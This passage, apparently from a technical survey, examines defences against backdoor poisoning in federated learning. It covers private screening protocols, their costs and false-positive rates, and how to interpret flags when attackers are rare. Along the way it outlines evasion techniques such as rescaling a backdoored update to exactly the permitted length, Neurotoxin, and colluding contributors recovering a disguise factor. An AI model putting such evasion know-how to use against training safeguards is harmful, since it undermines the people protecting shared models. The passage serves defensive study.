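The costs so far assume that the server can read every contribution. Many operators want to prevent that, because an update can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or even let someone reconstruct some of the examples. *FLGUARD* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the FLAME paper, describes the resulting dilemma, in which a defence against backdoors needs access to the updates that privacy protection must hide.

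### How masks hide contributions

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of a round's contributions. In the basic version, every pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for each parameter. One adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts the mask from its own. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock. On a clock numbered 0 to 99, for example, 120 becomes 20 and −7 becomes 93.

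| Contributor | True value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 31 + 84 | 20 |
| B | 7 | − 31 + 17 | 93 |
| C | 60 | − 84 − 17 | 59 |
| Sum | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The masks cancel in the sum because each is added once and subtracted once. C's value is far from the other two, but the server cannot detect this. If all three contributors had held the value 24, with masks of 40 between A and B, 56 between A and C, and 9 between B and C, they would have sent the same three numbers. The distances between the true values would then have been zero instead of 2, 53 and 55, so no calculation on the messages can recover the distances that Krum and FLAME need.

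Masking itself requires each contributor to generate *n* − 1 masks of *d* values, so the contributor's work grows with *nd*. Some later protocols reduce this work by pairing each contributor with only some of the others.

The server can still test the new model built from the sum. BaFFLe, for example, asks contributors to try the model on their own data. This can miss a backdoor, as can any test on data without the trigger. If the server does find a problem, it can only reject the whole round.

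### Computing distances on hidden values

Two servers can compare contributions that neither can read, provided they don't pool what they receive. Each contributor splits every value into two random shares. In this example, numbers wrap around at 100, so 105 counts as 5. For the value 5, a contributor might send 62 to one server and 43 to the other, which add up to 105. A second contributor, with the value 7, sends 18 and 89. Each server subtracts the second contributor's share from the first's, which gives 44 and 54. These add up to 98, which is equivalent to −2, the correct difference.

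The servers can subtract without communicating, but they have to communicate to square a number, because the result includes the product of one server's share and the other's. They therefore have to multiply jointly for every parameter and every pair of contributors. The work grows with *dn*², as it does without encryption, but each step takes far longer. Square roots and comparisons need another technique, garbled circuits, in which one server encrypts a logic circuit and the other runs it without seeing the inputs.

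For the private version of FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN, which would take too long on hidden values, with a simpler algorithm called DBSCAN. It treats two contributions as neighbours if they lie within a set distance of each other. The servers adjust this distance until one group contains exactly *n*/2 + 1 contributors. With 100 contributors, they keep 51 and exclude 49, even if nobody is malicious. This strictness sometimes helps. On photographs, the private version excluded all the attackers, while the ordinary version let some through. Both servers learn which contributors they excluded, but nothing else about those contributors' data.

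With 50 contributors and a model of 2.7 million parameters, a round took just under 13 minutes. With 100 contributors and the Reddit model of about 20 million parameters, it took about six hours. That is about 28 times as long, close to the factor of 30 expected if time grows with *dn*². At that rate, 1,000 contributors would need about 25 days per round for the Reddit model. The private version took up to about a thousand times as long as the ordinary one, even though a fast local network connected the two servers.

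Nguyen and colleagues consider six hours per round acceptable because rounds already have to wait for phones to become available. But they trained the Reddit model for 5,000 rounds, which would take about three and a half years at that rate. A hospital federation with a smaller model and fewer rounds could tolerate the delay more easily.

This design also assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude. Yordanov's bachelor's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (2025), implements FLAME with protection against servers that deviate from the protocol. Comparing pairs of contributions took most of the computation, while clipping and adding noise took comparatively little. Yordanov also tried revealing some intermediate statistics to save time. This didn't remove the computation needed to compare pairs, and he concludes that the time saved does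 not justify the loss of privacy.

### Disguising the distances

The system in *PRoVeFL* avoids most of the slow comparisons. Its servers use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted values. All contributions are multiplied by the same secret random number, *r*. The servers compute differences under encryption, then jointly decrypt the results. If *r* is 3, squared differences of 4 and 3,025 become 36 and 27,225. Multiplying by *r* doesn't change the order of the differences, so the servers can run the rest of Krum on unencrypted numbers.

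The table shows the traffic in GB that *PRoVeFL* reports for two servers and a model with 100,000 parameters.

| Contributors | Length check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

With 100 contributors, the unencrypted updates would total 40 MB, so Krum's traffic is more than 300 times as large. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 11 million parameters would need about 1.4 TB per round. FLTrust uses a single reference, so its traffic grows only in proportion to the number of contributors. Krum's traffic grows about as fast as the number of pairs up to 100 contributors, but only doubles between 100 and 200, while the number of pairs quadruples. The figure for 200 contributors may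 therefore be too low.

The disguise is also weaker than full encryption. Multiplying by *r* preserves the ratios between differences as well as their order, and the servers see a disguised difference for every parameter and every pair of contributors. Suppose two contributors, whose own values differ by 2, collude with one of the servers. If the disguised squared difference between them is 36, they can infer that *r* is 3 and then work out everyone else's values from the differences to their own. *PRoVeFL* argues in its security proof that each disguised value looks random on its own, but this does not rule out the attack.

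### Proving that an update is not too long

Contributors can instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their updates meet some condition without revealing the updates. In RoFL, each contributor proves that the length of its update is below a limit set by the server, and the server checks the proofs before adding up the masked updates. EIFFeL also combines secure aggregation with checks on each update. These checks don't compare contributors with one another, so the number of proofs grows in proportion to *n*, and each proof has to cover all *d* values.

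*PRoVeFL* compares several systems that can limit the size of updates. RoFL needed 278 seconds and 0.8 GB of traffic for a model with 62,000 parameters, and 79 minutes and 11.4 GB for one with 818,000. On the larger model, a two-server system called ELSA took 18 seconds and PRoVeFL's own system took about one second. PRoVeFL's designers ran this comparison, and the systems need different kinds of trust, since RoFL works with a single server while the other two need at least two, one of which must be honest.

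When PRoVeFL's servers limited only the largest value in each update, each contributor needed 0.73 seconds and sent 20 MB for a model with 500,000 parameters. Each server needed 1.0 second for 50 contributors, 1.8 for 100 and 3.5 for 200, so its time grew roughly in proportion to the number of contributors. With 200 contributors, a model five times as large increased the server's time by only about a fifth.

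Such checks are much faster than private clustering, but they ignore the direction of an update. An honest update of (3, 4) and its reverse, (−3, −4), both have length 5, so a limit of 6 accepts both. In the opening example with five contributors, a limit of 1.2 stops the attacker from sending −24 but allows −1.2. The mean then falls from 1.0 to 0.56, so the weaker attack still cancels almost half of the progress.

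Attackers can also adapt to the limit by rescaling the backdoored update to exactly the permitted length, as in constrain-and-scale. An update of length 50 passes a limit of 6 if the attacker multiplies every value by 6/50. The proof is valid because the rescaled update is short enough.

A lower limit on the length of updates leaves less room for an attack but also shortens honest updates. Nguyen and colleagues tested fixed limits on network traffic. A limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced the model's normal accuracy to zero. With a limit of 10, the backdoor always worked if at least 35% of the attackers' data was poisoned. FLAME sets the limit to the median length in each round, which worked much better, but the server then has to learn the lengths or find their median under encryption.

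Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that this problem affects every distance-based check. For contributors to learn from one another, the check must accept honest updates that differ from its reference, so it must also accept manipulations of about the same size. RoFL's reference is an all-zero update, so a manipulation can be as long as the longest update the server accepts.

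### Screening the sums of small groups

The server can also run secure aggregation within each group and compare the group averages, as in Bucketing, so that it sees no single contribution. With groups of size *g*, comparing all pairs of averages takes about 1/*g*² as much work as comparing all pairs of contributions, and the comparisons need no encryption. Masking also takes less work, because each contributor shares masks with the *g* − 1 others in its group instead of all *n* − 1 other contributors.

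However, averaging makes attackers harder to detect. Suppose honest values vary independently around the same mean and an attacker's value lies five standard deviations from it. In a group of four, the attacker shifts the average by 5/4 = 1.25 standard deviations. Averages of four honest values have half the standard deviation of single values, so this shift equals 2.5 standard deviations of the group average. In a group of 25, it equals only 1, which is common among honest groups. In general, averaging over a group of size *g* divides the attacker's distance, measured in standard deviations, by the square root of *g*.

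Smaller groups improve detection but protect privacy less. In a group of three, two members who collude with the server can subtract their own values from the sum and learn the third member's value. If 10% of contributors collude and the server forms the groups at random, this exposes about 1% of honest contributors in groups of three, but only about one in a billion in groups of ten. A dishonest server could expose more of them by choosing who goes in each group instead of assigning members at random.

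Overlapping groups are even worse because they can let the server calculate a single contributor's value without any accomplices. For example, if the server learned the sums for A and B (12), B and C (67), and A and C (65), it could calculate A's value as (12 + 65 − 67)/2 = 5. Each contributor must therefore belong to only one group per round.

Changing the groups between rounds creates a weaker form of the same problem. With 100 contributors in groups of five, the server gets 20 sums per round, so after five rounds it has as many sums as there are contributors. If each contributor sent the same update every round and the groups were sufficiently mixed, the server could solve for all the individual updates. Real updates change between rounds, so the server would get only estimates, but these could show which contributors differ consistently from the rest. The server could use them to trace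 a persistent attacker or to learn about an honest contributor's data. Phones that take part only once avoid this risk, but the server cannot identify attackers among them in this way.

### Proving that the server screened correctly

Contributors may also doubt that the server screened updates as promised. A dishonest server could exclude a hospital for other reasons and claim that the hospital's update looked abnormal. Han and colleagues therefore have the server produce a zero-knowledge proof that it ran their detection method correctly. The proof keeps each contributor's update hidden from the other contributors, but the server still sees every update.

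To create the proof, the server first converts the screening into a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Some operations, such as square roots, are easier to check than to express in this form. For a square root, the server supplies the answer, *x*, and proves that *x*² is at most the original number and (*x* + 1)² is at least that number. If it gives 7 as the square root of 50, it proves that 49 ≤ 50 ≤ 64.

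The finished proof is 128 bytes long, and a contributor can check it in 3 milliseconds, however large the computation was. Creating it takes much longer. On a machine with 16 processor cores, it took 33 seconds for a small image-recognition network, 96 seconds for a text model and 100 seconds for a larger image network. The text model required 2.9 times as many operations as the small image network, and its proof took 2.9 times as long to create.

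These times cover only the second-to-last layer of each model, which in the small network holds about 1/150 of the parameters. At the same speed, a proof for that whole network would take about 80 minutes per round. The work of proving grows at the same rate as the screening, with *nd* when each update is compared to a single reference and *dn*² when all pairs are compared. A valid proof shows that the server did the calculation correctly, but contributors also need a way to confirm that it used the updates they sent.

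In the multi-server system, the servers check one another's calculations instead. *PRoVeFL* states that this work grows with *d* but not with the number of contributors. But its description of Krum requires one check per parameter for every pair of contributors. With 100 contributors and 100,000 parameters split evenly between two servers, each server would have to make almost 250 million checks per round, unless it can combine them.

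## Why are honest contributors flagged, and how often?

Screening flags honest contributors for three main reasons. Some contributors hold unusual data, so their updates really are abnormal. Some screening rules exclude a share of contributions in every round, even when nobody is malicious. And a server that checks many features of each contribution will often find one that looks abnormal by chance. A better rule can avoid the routine exclusions and most of the chance flags. Flags caused by unusual data are harder to avoid, because an abnormality score doesn't show why a contribution is abnormal.

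### Unusual data

Suppose a model has two parameters and most honest contributors in a round send (1, 0). One honest hospital treats rare cases that require a change in the second parameter, so it sends (0.2, 0.98). An attacker sends (0.3, 0.95). The cosine similarity to the majority is 0.20 for the hospital and 0.30 for the attacker, so by this measure the hospital's contribution is more abnormal than the attacker's.

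No similarity threshold excludes the attacker without also excluding the hospital. If the server flags every contribution with a similarity below 0.35, it excludes both. A threshold of 0.25 excludes only the hospital, and 0.15 excludes neither. Euclidean distance doesn't help, because the hospital is farther from the majority (1.27) than the attacker is (1.18). Clustering by direction doesn't help either, because the hospital and the attacker have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and would probably end up in the same group.

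Excluding the hospital also prevents the model from learning anything that only the hospital's data could show. If eight other honest contributors send (1, 0), the average with the hospital is (0.91, 0.11). Without the hospital, the average is (1, 0), so the second parameter does not change.

Attackers in experiments can look just as ordinary. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) followed 100 contributors who trained a model on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten taking part in each round. One of the 100 was planting a backdoor. Like most researchers, Li and colleagues made the contributors' data differ by dividing a standard collection unevenly. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, and a lower value of its parameter α makes contributors differ more. With ten classes, each class makes up 10% of a contributor's data on average. The standard deviation is about 9 percentage points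 at α = 0.9 and 15 at α = 0.3, the value in this test.

Screening most often misjudged the honest contributors whose updates were longest and most variable. The attacker's updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones. Its data set was typical in size and class mix, while some honest contributors had large data sets with a very uneven mix of classes. When Li and colleagues plotted the last layer of each model along the two directions in which the models differed most, the attacker's models lay in the middle range.

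In such a federation, a limit on update length would penalise honest contributors before it affected the attacker. The evidence comes from one attacker with fairly typical data, which trained on images containing the trigger and did not enlarge its update. An attacker that multiplies its update to dominate the average would be easier to detect.

### Rules that always exclude somebody

Because k-means always forms two groups, a server that keeps only the larger one excludes honest contributors even when nobody is attacking. This happens in the safe rounds that Sameera and colleagues designed for GShield. If 25 honest contributors split into groups of 15 and 10, the server excludes 10 of them, a false-positive rate of 40% for that round. Auror sets a minimum gap between the two groups' centres, which prevents some of these exclusions.

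Other rules exclude a set number of contributions. Suppose the server removes 20 of 100 contributions when five are malicious. Even if it catches all five, it also removes 15 of the 95 honest ones, or 15.8%. If it catches none, it removes 20 of the 95, or 21.1%. In general,

false-positive rate = (*r* − *c*) / (*n* − *f*)

where *r* is the number of contributions that the server removes and *c* is the number of malicious ones among them. The rate reaches zero only if every removal is correct, which requires *r* to be no larger than *f*. The operator doesn't know *f* and has a reason to set *r* high, since too low a value lets attackers through. Krum is the extreme case, because it keeps a single contribution. With 100 contributions, five of them malicious, it discards at least 94 of the 95 honest ones.

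Published false-positive rates often reflect how many contributors a method excludes per round more than how well it recognises honest ones. In the main tests by Li and colleagues, each round had ten contributors, one of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, Multi-Krum flagged 93.5% of malicious contributions and 34.1% of honest ones, or 0.935 + 9 × 0.341 = 4.0 flags per round. With α = 0.3, the rates were 57.5% and 38.1%, which also gives 4.0 flags per round. When four contributors are excluded and only one is malicious, at least three of the nine honest contributors must be among them, so the false-positive rate cannot be lower than 33%, however good the scores are.

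FLAME's group-size rule requires it to keep a majority, so it can exclude at most four of ten contributors. On CIFAR-10 it excluded an average of four per round at both values of α, probably because the smallest permitted group is usually the densest. When three of the ten contributors were malicious and all planted the same backdoor, FLAME caught all three and flagged 14.3% of honest contributors, or one in seven, so it again excluded four per round. With one attacker, its false-positive rate was 33.4%. The rate was lower with three because attackers made up more of the four exclusions, although FLAME was no better at recognising honest contributors.

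The group-size rule also accounts for a result in *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) for 20 contributors, four of them malicious. The smallest group that FLAME can accept in that case has 11 members. If it excludes the other nine, including all four attackers, it excludes five of the 16 honest contributors, or 31%. *FedSurrogate* reports a false-positive rate of 31% to 32% on four image collections and under three attacks. If nobody had been malicious, excluding nine contributors would have meant a false-positive rate of 45%.

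### Many tests at once

A common statistical rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If honest values follow a bell curve, the rule flags only 0.27% of them. But a server may apply it to many features of the same contribution, such as the length of each layer or the average of its values, and flag the contribution if any one of them is abnormal. With 100 independent features, the share of honest contributions that it flags is

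1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰ ≈ 23.7%

With ten features, the share of honest contributions flagged is 2.7%, and with 1,000 it is 93.3%. Nothing is wrong with these contributions, but each feature the server checks is another chance for one to look unusual.

Features of a model update are rarely independent. If all 100 always rose and fell together, they would amount to a single test, and the rate would stay at 0.27%. Most real sets of features fall between that case and full independence. The 0.27% figure also assumes a bell curve. For some distributions, as many as 11% of values lie three or more standard deviations from the mean, so even a single test can flag far more than 0.27% of honest contributors.

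The problem is worst for a server that tests every parameter. The digit recogniser described at the beginning has 1,663,370 parameters, and a normal contribution would have about 4,500 values outside the three-sigma limits. A server that excluded contributors for a single such value would exclude everybody, which Auror's 50% rule prevents.

An elliptic envelope also avoids repeated tests, by combining all the measurements into one distance. The threshold for that distance must rise with the number of measurements, because many small deviations add up. With 18 uncorrelated measurements, an honest contribution typically lies about 4.2 standard deviations from the average, so a threshold of three would flag 96% of honest contributions.

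Repeated rounds also give honest contributors more chances to be flagged. If a server wrongly flags 1.1% of honest contributions and the flags are independent, an honest contributor who takes part in 100 rounds has a 67% chance of at least one flag. Flags caused by chance are spread across contributors, whereas unusual data gets the same contributors flagged repeatedly. Both patterns appeared in F-Secure's live trial, where most of the flagged computers were flagged once and a few dozen were flagged repeatedly.

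An average false-positive rate doesn't show whether wrongful flags are spread evenly or keep falling on the same contributors. In a federation of 20 honest hospitals, a rate of 10% means two wrongful flags per round on average. These could be spread so that each hospital misses about one round in ten, which would do little damage. But if the server excluded the same two hospitals every round, the model would never learn from their patients.

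### Measured rates

Few papers on screening report a false-positive rate, and many give only the accuracy of the finished model. The table shows false-positive rates on CIFAR-10 from two papers that report them. The results with 20 contributors come from Abacha and colleagues, who designed FedSurrogate, and those with ten come from Li and colleagues, who designed Coward.

| Method | Data split | Attack | Attackers | Malicious flagged (%) | Honest flagged (%) |
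|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | α = 0.5 | Three backdoors | 4 of 20 | 99.0–99.8 | 5.2–9.1 |
| FedSurrogate | α = 0.5 | Backdoor in selected layers | 4 of 20 | 95.5 | 16.4 |
| FLAME | α = 0.5 | Three backdoors | 4 of 20 | 99.8–100 | 31.9 |
| FoolsGold | α = 0.5 | Three backdoors | 4 of 20 | 58.0–99.3 | 32.5–42.1 |
| AlignIns | α = 0.5 | Three backdoors | 4 of 20 | 30.5–35.0 | 40.3–42.2 |
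| FLShield | α = 0.5 | Three backdoors | 4 of 20 | 12.0–12.5 | 5.4–9.3 |
| FedGrad | α = 0.5 | Three backdoors | 4 of 20 | 1.0–100 | 54.2–98.0 |
| Snowball | α = 0.5 | Three backdoors | 4 of 20 | 100 | 87.6 |
| Coward | α = 0.9 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 99.0 | 3.9 |
| Coward | α = 0.3 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 99.0 | 9.6 |
| BackdoorIndicator | α = 0.9 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 97.5 | 23.0 |
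| BackdoorIndicator | α = 0.3 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 93.0 | 31.0 |
| FLAME | α = 0.9 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 99.0 | 33.4 |
| FLAME | α = 0.3 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 62.0 | 37.5 |
| Multi-Krum | α = 0.9 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 93.5 | 34.1 |
| Multi-Krum | α = 0.3 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 57.5 | 38.1 |
| DeepSight | α = 0.9 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 74.0 | 60.3 |
| DeepSight | α = 0.3 | Simple backdoor | 1 of 10 | 57.0 | 44.8 |

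The three backdoors in the tests with 20 contributors differ in how the attackers plant them. In a centralised attack, every attacker trains with the complete trigger, while in a distributed attack each trains with only a piece of it. The third, Neurotoxin, mainly alters parameters that honest contributors rarely change, so that later rounds do not overwrite the backdoor.

FedSurrogate, which checks suspects a second time before treating them as malicious, did better on the other three image collections. It flagged about 1% of honest contributors on handwritten digits and on clothing, and 2.3% to 7.9% on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Abacha and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 10% for all data sets and attacks, compared with 31% to 32% for FLAME, the nearest method of comparable effectiveness. Their claim holds for the three main attacks, but an attack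 that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor raised FedSurrogate's rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%.

The FedSurrogate paper states that its method had the lowest rate of flagging honest contributors in every combination of data and attack, but its own results contradict this. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold caught 99.8% of attackers and flagged 1.0% of honest contributors, while FedSurrogate caught 98.8% and flagged 7.9%. FoolsGold did far worse in most other tests, but no method was best in all of them.

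A low false-positive rate means little if the screening also misses the attackers, since a server that flags nobody has a false-positive rate of zero. FLShield, which has trusted participants test the updates on their own data, flagged fewer than 10% of honest contributors on CIFAR-10 but caught only about one attacker in eight.

Snowball wrongly excluded 87.6% of honest contributors, or about 14 of the 16, so it apparently kept only two contributors per round. Abacha and colleagues left out one of Snowball's training stages to fit their limit of 100 rounds, and the complete method might exclude fewer.

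The set-up made attackers easier to recognise than they might be elsewhere. Malicious contributors went through their data five times per round and honest ones twice, so the attackers' models could move further from the shared one. All 20 contributors took part in every round, which let FedSurrogate build a history of each. In the tests by Li and colleagues, only ten of 100 contributors took part in a round, and the attacker trained at the same learning rate as the honest ones. These differences may explain why FLAME caught practically every attacker in the first set-up but only 62% in Li and colleagues' more heterogeneous setting.

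Honest contributors who look unusual can shield an attacker, as FLAME's results on CIFAR-100 show. With α = 0.9, FLAME caught 97% of malicious contributions and flagged 22.6% of honest ones. In the more heterogeneous setting, α = 0.3, it caught only 5%, although the share of honest contributions it flagged rose by only about ten percentage points, to 32.8%. It excluded about three of the ten contributors per round in both settings, but with α = 0.3 nearly all of those excluded were honest. Choosing three at random would have caught the attacker 30% of the time. FLAME did much worse because the attacker looked more normal than many honest contributors, as in the hospital example.

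Some methods try to avoid this by testing each model's behaviour instead of comparing contributors. In Coward, the server trains a hidden pattern, called a watermark, into the shared model before sending it out. Planting a backdoor tends to erase the watermark, while honest training mostly preserves it, so the server flags contributors whose models have lost it. But honest contributors with very lopsided data may also erase it. On CIFAR-10, Coward's false-positive rate rose from 3.9% to 9.6% as contributors' data became more lopsided. The rate also varied from 1.8% to 23.7% depending on how the server planted the watermark.

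BackdoorIndicator, an older method, trains the shared model on unrelated images with random labels. A backdoor tends to preserve these labels, so the server flags contributors whose models still give them. But neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with great confidence, so an honest model may give the expected labels by accident. On CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was 14% when the server used photographs from CIFAR-100, 24% with handwritten characters and 57% with random noise.

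These rates are far higher than the 0.05% to 0.2% in F-Secure's live trial. But F-Secure's envelope screened simple counts, learned from a very large sample of normal contributions and did not have to exclude anyone. Its low rate is therefore not a good guide to the rate an operator could expect when screening neural network parameters.

### Accuracy when data differ

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares the same defences on even and heterogeneous data, though it does not count wrongful exclusions. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that manipulate updates. Contributors trained with FedSGD, in which each takes a single training step before the server averages the results. The heterogeneous data used α = 0.5.

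| Method | Even data (%) | Heterogeneous data (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4 | 51.1 | −6.3 |
| **Excludes contributions** | | | |
| DeepSight | 64.0 | 23.6 | −40.4 |
| Auror | 65.9 | 28.7 | −37.2 |
| FLAME | 74.6 | 51.7 | −22.9 |
| DnC | 75.2 | 52.3 | −22.9 |
| Krum | 65.8 | 43.9 | −21.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1 | 46.0 | −21.1 |
| Bucketing | 41.1 | 24.2 | −16.9 |
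| **Keeps every contributor** | | | |
| Median | 71.4 | 61.0 | −10.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 62.6 | 56.1 | −6.5 |
| Geometric median | 66.7 | 63.4 | −3.3 |
| Limit on length | 65.8 | 63.5 | −2.3 |

On even data, Auror and DeepSight both did better than plain averaging. On heterogeneous data, both did worse than no defence. The other methods that exclude whole contributions lost between 17 and 23 percentage points, while methods that limit extreme values but keep every contributor lost between 2 and 10.

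This pattern fits wrongful exclusion but does not measure it, because missed attackers also lower accuracy. When data are heterogeneous, honest updates are more spread out, so attackers can do more harm without standing out. Zhang and colleagues report that some defences learnt slowly on heterogeneous data because of strict outlier filtering. This supports wrongful exclusion as an explanation, but they gave these defences a lower learning rate, which may have affected the results.

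Tests without an attack come closer to isolating the effect of wrongful exclusions, because every excluded contributor is honest. Averaged over all the defences, accuracy in these tests fell from 74.7% on even data to 63.0% on heterogeneous data. Part of this drop would have occurred even if the server had excluded nobody, because heterogeneous data make training harder.

The losses were much smaller when contributors trained for longer before sending their updates. Auror's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 61.2%, still above the 56.8% for plain averaging on heterogeneous data. Multi-Krum lost about two points and DnC about one, but Krum, which keeps only one contribution, still lost 16. Longer training probably reduced the losses because a single training step reflects one small batch of examples, so honest updates differ by chance as well as because of their data.

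Accuracy figures from Abacha and colleagues suggest that excluding a contributor does more harm when contributors hold different data. With CIFAR-10 data spread evenly across contributors, the model reached 87.1% accuracy with Snowball and 92.2% with plain averaging, a difference of five points. With heterogeneous data, the figures were 54.9% and 90.1%, a difference of 35 points. Snowball's false-positive rate was almost identical in all 12 tests on heterogeneous data, so it probably excluded about as many contributors when the data was evenly spread. Two contributors can represent the rest reasonably well when everyone holds similar data, but when data differ, excluding a contributor may remove most of the examples of some class.

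Some losses of accuracy have other causes. On CIFAR-100, the model was about 13 points less accurate with FLAME than with plain averaging when data were heterogeneous, but the gap was already 11.5 points when data were evenly distributed. FLAME's group-size rule and added noise probably lower accuracy in both cases.

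## How much does a flag prove when attackers are rare?

An operator needs to know how likely a flagged contribution is to be malicious. This probability, called precision, depends on how common attackers are as well as how good the screening is, so it can't be worked out from the false-positive rate alone.

Let *p* be the share of contributions that are malicious, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

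precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

The top line is the share of all contributions that are both malicious and flagged. The bottom line adds those that are honest and flagged. Suppose the server screens 1,000 contributions, catches 95% of the malicious ones and flags 10% of the honest ones. On average it gets these results:

| Malicious share | Malicious contributions | Malicious and flagged | Honest and flagged | Precision |
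|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.5 | 99 | 8.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.95 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

The screening is equally good in all three rows. A flag multiplies the odds that a contribution is malicious by TPR/FPR, here 9.5. If 1% of contributions are malicious, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 9.5:99, so a flagged contribution is still probably honest.

Catching more attackers hardly improves precision. If 1% of contributions are malicious, raising the true-positive rate to 100% would increase precision only from 8.8% to 9.2%. To reach a precision of 90%, the server would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, or one wrongful flag for every 940 honest contributions. If only 0.1% of contributions are malicious, it would need a rate of about one in 9,500.

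The argument is well known in computer security from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that catches every break-in can wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are genuine. The anomaly detectors he reviewed all had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed.

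Axelsson chose these frequencies as reasonable assumptions and did not measure them. His main worry was that staff would stop responding to alarms. A server in collaborative learning usually acts on a flag automatically, which avoids that problem but also means nobody notices that most of the excluded contributors are honest.

Bayes' rule also shows what the rates measured in experiments would mean at other attacker shares. The table's rates for FLAME and Coward come from the tests on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors per round and α = 0.9. For FedSurrogate, the table uses the least favourable rates that Abacha and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 under their three main attacks. F-Secure's row combines the highest daily rate in its live trial with the detection rate from an earlier test.

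| Method | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged | Precision at 20% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 99% | 33.4% | 43% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| FedSurrogate | 99% | 9.1% | 73% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Coward | 99% | 3.9% | 86% | 20% | 2.5% |
| F-Secure's envelope | 99.5% | 0.2% | 99% | 83% | 33% |

The calculation uses the same rates however rare attackers are. It therefore overstates how much a flag from FLAME proves, because FLAME's false-positive rate rises as attackers become rarer.

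Published precision figures need the same conversion. The 2025 paper *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* reports a precision of 86% to 92% for FLAME against the Neurotoxin backdoor on five image collections. A method with that precision when a fifth of contributors are malicious would have a precision of only about 20% to 32% when 1% are.

### How common attackers are

Researchers usually make 10% to 30% of contributors malicious in their experiments, and some go higher. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), for instance, tests shares from 10% to 40%. High shares are useful for finding out where a defence breaks, but they are little guide to the share an operator will face.

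Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, estimate that the realistic share of attackers in phone systems is far lower, at most 0.1% for those who only corrupt the data on a device and 0.01% for those who break into the device and manipulate its updates. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean controlling 250 million phones. Buying enough phones for a 10% share, at about $25 each, would cost $2.5 billion. An attacker could take over other people's phones instead, but would have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Using those phones to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud might be more profitable. An insider at the app's maker might reach a double-digit share, but would probably also control the server, in which case no screening by the server would help.

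If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a system that selects 50 phones per round receives about one malicious contribution every 200 rounds. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it wrongly flags about 1,000 honest contributions in those 200 rounds.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a newer, higher estimate in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They consider attacker shares of 1% to 10% practical, provided the server selects contributors at random, and larger shares economically implausible. At 1% to 10%, the rates in the first table would give a precision of 8.8% to 51%. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators they examined, only three list a robust rule such as Krum, and most rely on plain averaging.

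Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, based their estimate on surveys and discussions with experts, and Chen and colleagues took their range from earlier research. Neither estimate is a count of real attackers, and there is little to count because NIST's catalogue contains no confirmed attack on a federated system. An operator therefore doesn't know *p* to within a factor of a hundred, and the precision of a flag is uncertain by nearly as much.

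A serious objection to the low estimates is also that attackers can create contributors instead of breaking into existing ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes research that assumes less than 1% of contributors are compromised from research that assumes more than 10% are fake. The paper assumes that an attacker can rent hijacked devices, such as routers and cameras, for $1 each, and that one in a hundred runs the target application and holds real data. A hundred fake contributors then cost $100, while a hundred compromised ones with real data cost $10,000. In a system with 1,000 honest contributors, an attacker needs 112 fakes to reach a 10% share.

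This applies to some services more than others. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri have proper protection against fake accounts, but they think applications built on third-party software and models that learn from social-media users are vulnerable. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that attacks through fake accounts don't happen. They argue that a provider that lets in millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning. They may be right about the order, but their advice doesn't lower the share of attackers at a provider that hasn't followed it.

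Fake accounts also make the share of malicious contributions vary over time. Suppose 990 of 1,000 rounds contain no attacker, and fake accounts send 20% of the contributions in the other ten. With 1,000 contributions per round and the same rates as before, 1.9% of flags are correct across all rounds, but 70% are correct during the attack. The number of flags in a round is then more informative than any single flag, since it jumps from about 100 to about 270. If the share were 1%, the number would rise only to about 108, which is within the normal variation.

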